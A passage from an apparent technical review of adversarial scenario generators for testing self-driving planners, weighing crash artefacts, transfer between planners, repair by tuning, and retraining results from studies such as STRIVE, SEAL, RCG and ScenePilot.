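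Whether a filter is worth using depends on its error rates and on what the developer needs. Suppose that 30 of 100 generated crashes reveal genuine faults and 70 are artefacts, and that a filter removes 80% of the artefacts but also half of the genuine faults. It leaves 15 genuine faults and 14 artefacts, so engineers examine 29 crashes by hand instead of 100, but they never see the other 15 faults. That may be acceptable for a developer who only wants to know whether a new version is better, but it is a bad trade-off for one who is looking for the last serious defect before release.

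### Where artefacts come from

Some of a replay ego's collisions are artefacts because it cannot brake. If the slower car in the example changes lanes 40 m ahead instead of 10 m, a replay ego holding 20 m/s still hits it four seconds later, although almost any driver would have slowed down. STRIVE hit its replay ego in 43.7% of scenes and its reactive, rule-based planner in 27.4%. Rempe and colleagues found that the replay ego was much easier to cut off because the rule-based planner reacted in time. In *SEAL*, Stoler and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing generators only against replay or fixed rule-based egos, because this reveals little about how the adversaries would fare against more sophisticated ones.

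A fixed adversary path causes the opposite problem, because the adversary cannot react. Suppose the path contains a cut-in after five seconds, timed to leave a gap of 10 m. If the planner drives 2 m/s faster than expected, the ego vehicle will be 10 m further on by then, which closes the gap. The adversary changes lanes anyway and hits the ego vehicle. A human driver might have noticed the car alongside and waited.

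An adversary can also have too much information about what the ego vehicle will do. At the end of STRIVE's search, its stand-in for the planner was on average 1.23 m from the real rule-based planner's position, less than a third of the car's length. RCG instead uses earlier runs of the same scene. These are almost as good as a forecast when the planner is deterministic, because it drives the same way each time until the adversary does something new.

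A human driver who changes lanes without looking usually finds the space empty, but an adversary that can predict traffic can choose the moment that leads to a crash. Feasibility checks and likelihood scores can miss this problem because each of the adversary's movements may be ordinary. The dangerous timing occurs unrealistically often, and a tester can correct for that only by estimating exposure, which is how often the same situation would arise in real driving.

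Replayed background traffic can create failures even in scenes without an attack. In SEAL's tests, all vehicles except the ego vehicle and the adversary follow their recorded paths, and in unmodified scenes the adversary does too. Stoler and colleagues describe an unmodified scene in which a planner trained on CAT scenarios hesitates during a merge, slows down and is hit from behind. They treat this as a weakness of the planner, but the car behind was following its recorded path and could not brake, so a real driver might have avoided the collision.

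If the planner works from camera images, the generated images could also cause a failure. Xu and colleagues controlled for this by rendering the original scenes with the same video generator, without an adversary. UniAD's planned paths collided in 0.29% of the original samples, 0.32% of the re-rendered ones, and 3.95% of the adversarial ones. Rendering alone therefore explains very little of the increase.

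A weak test planner distorts results in a different way. The learned controllers that Ruan and colleagues used for their main results receive four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the speed, the turning speed, and whether there is a vehicle in front. Such a controller has no direct information about a car approaching from the side. In the RCG experiments, the planner trained without adversaries reached its goal in only 49.8% of ordinary scenes, while a replay of the human driver succeeded in all of them. The faults in these planners are real, so their failures are not strictly artefacts, but they may reveal nothing about a planner that anyone would put on the road.

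### Transfer between planners

If scenes generated against one planner transfer, meaning they also make other planners crash, the attack does not depend on a quirk of the first planner. Transfer does not by itself show a planner fault, because an adversary that rams a stationary ego vehicle also transfers perfectly. Poor transfer can be more informative, since any planner that avoids a crash shows that the scene was survivable.

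Ruan and colleagues used ScenePilot to generate 100 scenes in which the ego vehicle turns left across traffic. They attacked Autopilot, the driver built into the CARLA simulator, then ran the scenes with six other planners. They did the same with KING, the gradient-based generator.

| Planner | Type | Crashes with ScenePilot | Crashes with KING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | CARLA's built-in driver | 11% | 9% |
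| AIM-BEV | Learned, receives exact scene data | 15% | 0% |
| TransFuser | Learned, uses raw sensor data | 16% | 4% |
| BehaviorAgent | Rule-based | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 | Learned, four inputs | 57% | 20% |
| SAC | Learned, four inputs | 79% | 60% |
| PPO | Learned, four inputs | 88% | 96% |

Most of PPO's crashes were avoidable. Of the 100 scenes, PPO crashed in 88 and TransFuser in 16, so TransFuser avoided a crash in at least 72 of the scenes where PPO crashed. Autopilot survived 89 scenes, so at most 11 could have been impossible for every planner to survive. Some of the other planners may have survived by luck, for example by reaching the junction after the danger had passed. Luck is a less likely explanation for Autopilot, because ScenePilot designed the attacks against it.

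The results also show how much a collision rate depends on the planner. ScenePilot's overall rate of 89.3% is an average over SAC, PPO and TD3 across eight types of scenario. On the left turns, Autopilot, AIM-BEV and TransFuser averaged 14%. Ruan and colleagues also raised the overall rate by training ScenePilot for 3,000 episodes on each route and keeping only the ten most dangerous runs. They acknowledge that choosing these runs with a single planner may favour failures that planner is especially prone to.

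Whether PPO crashes in left turns depends on what the other cars do. It crashed in only about 20% of left turns in scenes from two older generators, so ScenePilot's adversary clearly makes the situation harder. The crashes also happen in ordinary traffic. When Ruan and colleagues added 50 ordinary vehicles to left-turn scenes generated against SAC, the average crash rate of the three simple controllers changed only from 89% to 91%.

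None of this shows that the adversaries are plausible, since a planner may well survive a manoeuvre that no driver would make. The published rates also don't show whether Autopilot, AIM-BEV and TransFuser crashed in the same scenes. The three planners' crashes could cover as few as 16 scenes or as many as 42. If all three crashed in the same scenes, a developer should check whether any planner could have avoided those crashes. If the scenes were mostly different, each planner probably has weaknesses of its own, and most of the crashes were avoidable, because at least one other planner got through the same scene.

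Xu and colleagues tested whether failures transfer between four models that plan a path from camera images. They took the adversarial scenes in which one model failed and ran the other three on them. Depending on the pair, the second model failed in 44.7% to 85.1% of these scenes, which they take as a sign of shared weaknesses.

These rates are hard to interpret without the failure rate in all the scenes. A scene contains about 39 samples, and a model fails the scene if its planned path collides in at least one of them. SparseDrive, the model with the lowest collision rate, had a collision within three seconds in 2.43% of all samples. If these collisions were spread at random, SparseDrive would fail in

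$$1 - (1 - 0.0243)^{39} \approx 62\%$$

of the scenes without any selection. Collisions tend to cluster in particular scenes, so the true figure is lower, but nobody can tell from the published rates how much of the apparent transfer would remain.

The test has an advantage over ScenePilot's in that a safe path is known for every scene the model fails, because Xu and colleagues kept only scenes in which the recorded path stays safe. But the test is open loop, so a plan that leads to a collision in three seconds counts as a failure even if the model would have corrected it a second later.

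### Diagnosis and repair

A failure is much stronger evidence of a planner fault if engineers can name the fault, correct it and see the crashes disappear. Rempe and colleagues attempted this with STRIVE. They described each crash by the adversary's direction and heading relative to the ego vehicle at impact, used k-means clustering to sort the crashes into ten groups of similar impacts, and labelled the groups by looking at examples.

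Head-on crashes were the most common type. Rempe and colleagues attributed the rule-based planner's head-on crashes to its inability to change lanes. The number of these crashes does not prove this diagnosis, because the replay ego, which has no planner, was also prone to them. Better evidence is that every setting of the planner failed in most of the head-on crashes and most of the crashes from behind. The developers therefore could not fix the problem by tuning the planner and would have to add a new ability.

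This result supports the claim that an unlikely attack can expose a real defect. Few drivers steer into oncoming traffic, but a planner that can't leave its lane will also have trouble with a fallen tree or a stopped lorry. However, Rempe and colleagues built the planner themselves and chose it partly because they knew how it fails, so finding this defect doesn't show how often STRIVE would find unknown ones.

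They then tried to improve the planner by tuning settings such as maximum speed and acceleration. The table shows results on scenes not used for tuning.

| Planner | Crashes in generated scenes | Crashes in regular scenes | Mean collision speed in generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on regular scenes | 68.6% | 4.6% | 10.5 m/s |
| Tuned on regular and generated scenes | 51.4% | 6.0% | 13.9 m/s |
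| Separate settings for dangerous situations | 54.3% | 4.6% | 10.9 m/s |

Tuning on both kinds of scene reduced crashes in generated scenes by 17.2 percentage points and increased them in regular scenes by 1.4 points. If a share $q$ of the situations on the road were like the generated ones, the change would reduce the total number of crashes only if

$$17.2\,q > 1.4\,(1 - q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > 7.5\%.$$

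Real traffic is far less dangerous than that. The regular crash rate of 4.6% is also far higher than any real driver's, so the threshold is only an illustration. Still, it shows that a planner can do better on a generated test set while getting worse overall.

The mean collision speed also raises doubt, because it rose from 10.5 to 13.9 m/s after the tuning. The new settings probably made the planner drive faster, and some of the remaining crashes became more severe. If the tuning had produced this rise only by preventing some crashes and leaving the others as they were, the prevented crashes would have had a mean speed of only about 0.3 m/s, which is barely a touch. Faster driving also fits Rempe and colleagues' observation that the planner drove too aggressively in regular scenes after this tuning.

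The third version avoids both problems. It keeps the original settings for regular traffic and adds a second set for dangerous situations, and a small network chooses between them based on the last two seconds of traffic. By the same calculation, the crashes it prevented had a mean speed of about 9 m/s, so it seems to have avoided genuine collisions. It crashed at the same rate as a version whose switching was set in advance. But the network learned to recognise danger from STRIVE's own scenes, so it may partly be recognising STRIVE's adversaries. A test on real near misses would show whether it also switches in those situations.

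The test set was probably small. The three crash rates in generated scenes are consistent with 24, 18 and 19 crashes in 35 scenes, although a larger set would also fit. With 35 scenes, the improvement from 68.6% to 51.4% would mean six fewer crashes overall.

### Training on generated scenes

A stricter test is to train planners on generated scenes and evaluate them on recorded ones. If the adversaries are mostly artefacts, the planners should learn little that helps in recorded scenes, and may even learn bad habits. In *SEAL*, Stoler and colleagues note that many earlier studies tested a planner on scenarios from the same generator that had trained it, which can reward adaptation to that generator. They instead tested on 100 unmodified scenes from the Waymo log in which the interacting road users had danger scores in the top fifth.

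The RCG study uses the same kind of test. Each planner trained in simulation for a fixed number of steps, with four random seeds. A run succeeds if the ego vehicle reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over the seeds. The last column repeats how much the acceleration of each generator's adversaries differed from that of recorded drivers.

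| Adversaries in training | Success in hard scenes | Success in ordinary scenes | Acceleration distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% (4.9) | 49.8% (3.7) | – |
| GOOSE | 23.0% (8.2) | 43.5% (8.1) | 0.617 |
| CAT | 29.5% (10.7) | 50.5% (3.6) | 0.291 |
| CAT with RCG | 33.2% (4.5) | 52.2% (6.4) | 0.281 |
| SEAL | 36.5% (10.2) | 54.5% (6.3) | 0.160 |
| SEAL with RCG | 36.5% (3.3) | 55.5% (4.0) | 0.117 |

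The order supports the argument for filtering. Planners did better in both kinds of scene when the adversaries they trained against accelerated more like recorded drivers, except that SEAL and SEAL with RCG tied in the hard scenes. Training with GOOSE, whose adversaries were the least realistic, gave worse results than training without a generator. Planners succeeded least often in CAT's scenarios, but training on them hardly helped. However, SEAL's adversaries react to the ego vehicle and CAT's do not, so reactivity rather than realistic acceleration could explain much of SEAL's advantage.

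With only four seeds, most of the differences are uncertain. SEAL with RCG improved success in hard scenes by 7.5 percentage points over training without adversaries, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 15. Plain SEAL improved it by the same amount, but its results varied so much between seeds that the interval runs from about −8 to 23. CAT's gain of half a point could easily be zero. The intervals also don't include the uncertainty from using just 100 test scenes.

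RCG did not raise SEAL's average in hard scenes, but it reduced the standard deviation from 10.2 to 3.3, which would matter to a developer who can do only one training run. However, if the two methods were equally variable, a difference this large would arise about one time in ten.

The earlier SEAL paper reports medians instead of means. In hard scenes, the median success rate was 28% for planners trained without adversaries, 19% with GOOSE, 24% with CAT and 38% with SEAL. SEAL ranks first and GOOSE last in both papers, which is some evidence that those rankings are reliable. Planners trained with CAT did slightly better than those trained without adversaries in one paper and slightly worse in the other, so CAT's effect is probably small.

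The mix of failures also changed. Across seven kinds of test scene, some recorded and some generated, planners trained without adversaries crashed in 39.0% of runs and left the road in 24.9%. After training with CAT, they crashed in 28.5% and left the road in 34.7%. Their total success rate barely changed. They had apparently learned to avoid other cars by swerving off the road. Combining CAT with RCG left the crash rate almost the same and reduced the off-road rate to 31.0%, which may be because less aggressive adversaries made swerving necessary less often.

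One result supports the argument against filtering. When Stoler and colleagues repeated the SEAL version of RCG without the real crash data, average success over the seven kinds of scene fell from 42.8% to 38.4%, slightly below the 39.8% of plain SEAL. So the benefit may come from the crashes, which an ordinary traffic log lacks. They give no standard deviations for this comparison, and the difference is similar in size to the variation between seeds in the other results.

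Ruan and colleagues report a much larger improvement. They further trained the SAC controller that ScenePilot had attacked on generated scenes, separately for each of eight scenario types. In each type, eight of the ten routes provided the training scenes, and the other two provided about 40 test scenes from several generators. The average crash rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2% after training on ScenePilot's scenes and to 13.4% after training on ChatScene's.

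ScenePilot's advantage over ChatScene comes from two types of scenario. In lane changes, the crash rate was 12.5% with ScenePilot and 55.0% with ChatScene, and in left turns it was 7.5% and 40.0%. In the other six types, ChatScene had a lower average crash rate than ScenePilot, 2.1% compared with 6.3%, so neither generator is better for training in general.

A planner can also avoid crashes by not driving. Ruan and colleagues knew that long training can teach the planner to stop, so they compared versions from different stages of training and reported the one with the fewest crashes among those that completed more than 30% of the route. The attacks typically begin after the first 30%, so a planner that stopped just beyond that point would still qualify. The overall score, which includes route completion, rose from 0.525 to 0.898, so stopping is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.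 But if the researchers chose the version by its results on the test scenes, the reported crash rate is too low.

All these test scenes contain adversaries. Ruan and colleagues do not report how the retrained controllers drive in ordinary traffic, where STRIVE's planner became worse after tuning. The controllers also still receive only four numbers. They may have learned to drive more cautiously on this type of route without learning to recognise the threat.

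### Comparing generated failures with failures on the road

The hard scenes in the SEAL and RCG studies come from real driving, but they are not examples of failure, because the human driver got through nearly all of them. Replaying the recorded path succeeds in 97%. To find out whether generated failures predict real ones, researchers would need a planner that has crashed on public roads. They could give a generator ordinary scenes recorded before those crashes and check whether the scenarios it generates expose the same weaknesses. SAC, PPO, TD3 and CARLA's Autopilot drive only in simulation, so they have no such crash history. Xu and colleagues say that their open-loop tests do not replace closed-loop and real-world validation.

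The reverse comparison would take more driving. If a generator finds a failure that never happens on the road, the failure may be an artefact or may just be rare. Suppose a fault is estimated to cause one crash in 50,000 miles, as in the earlier calculation for the cut-in. The vehicle would have to drive about 150,000 miles without such a crash before the developer could reject that estimate with 95% confidence. If the estimate were one crash in 10 million miles, the vehicle would have to drive 30 million miles, all with the same version of the planner.
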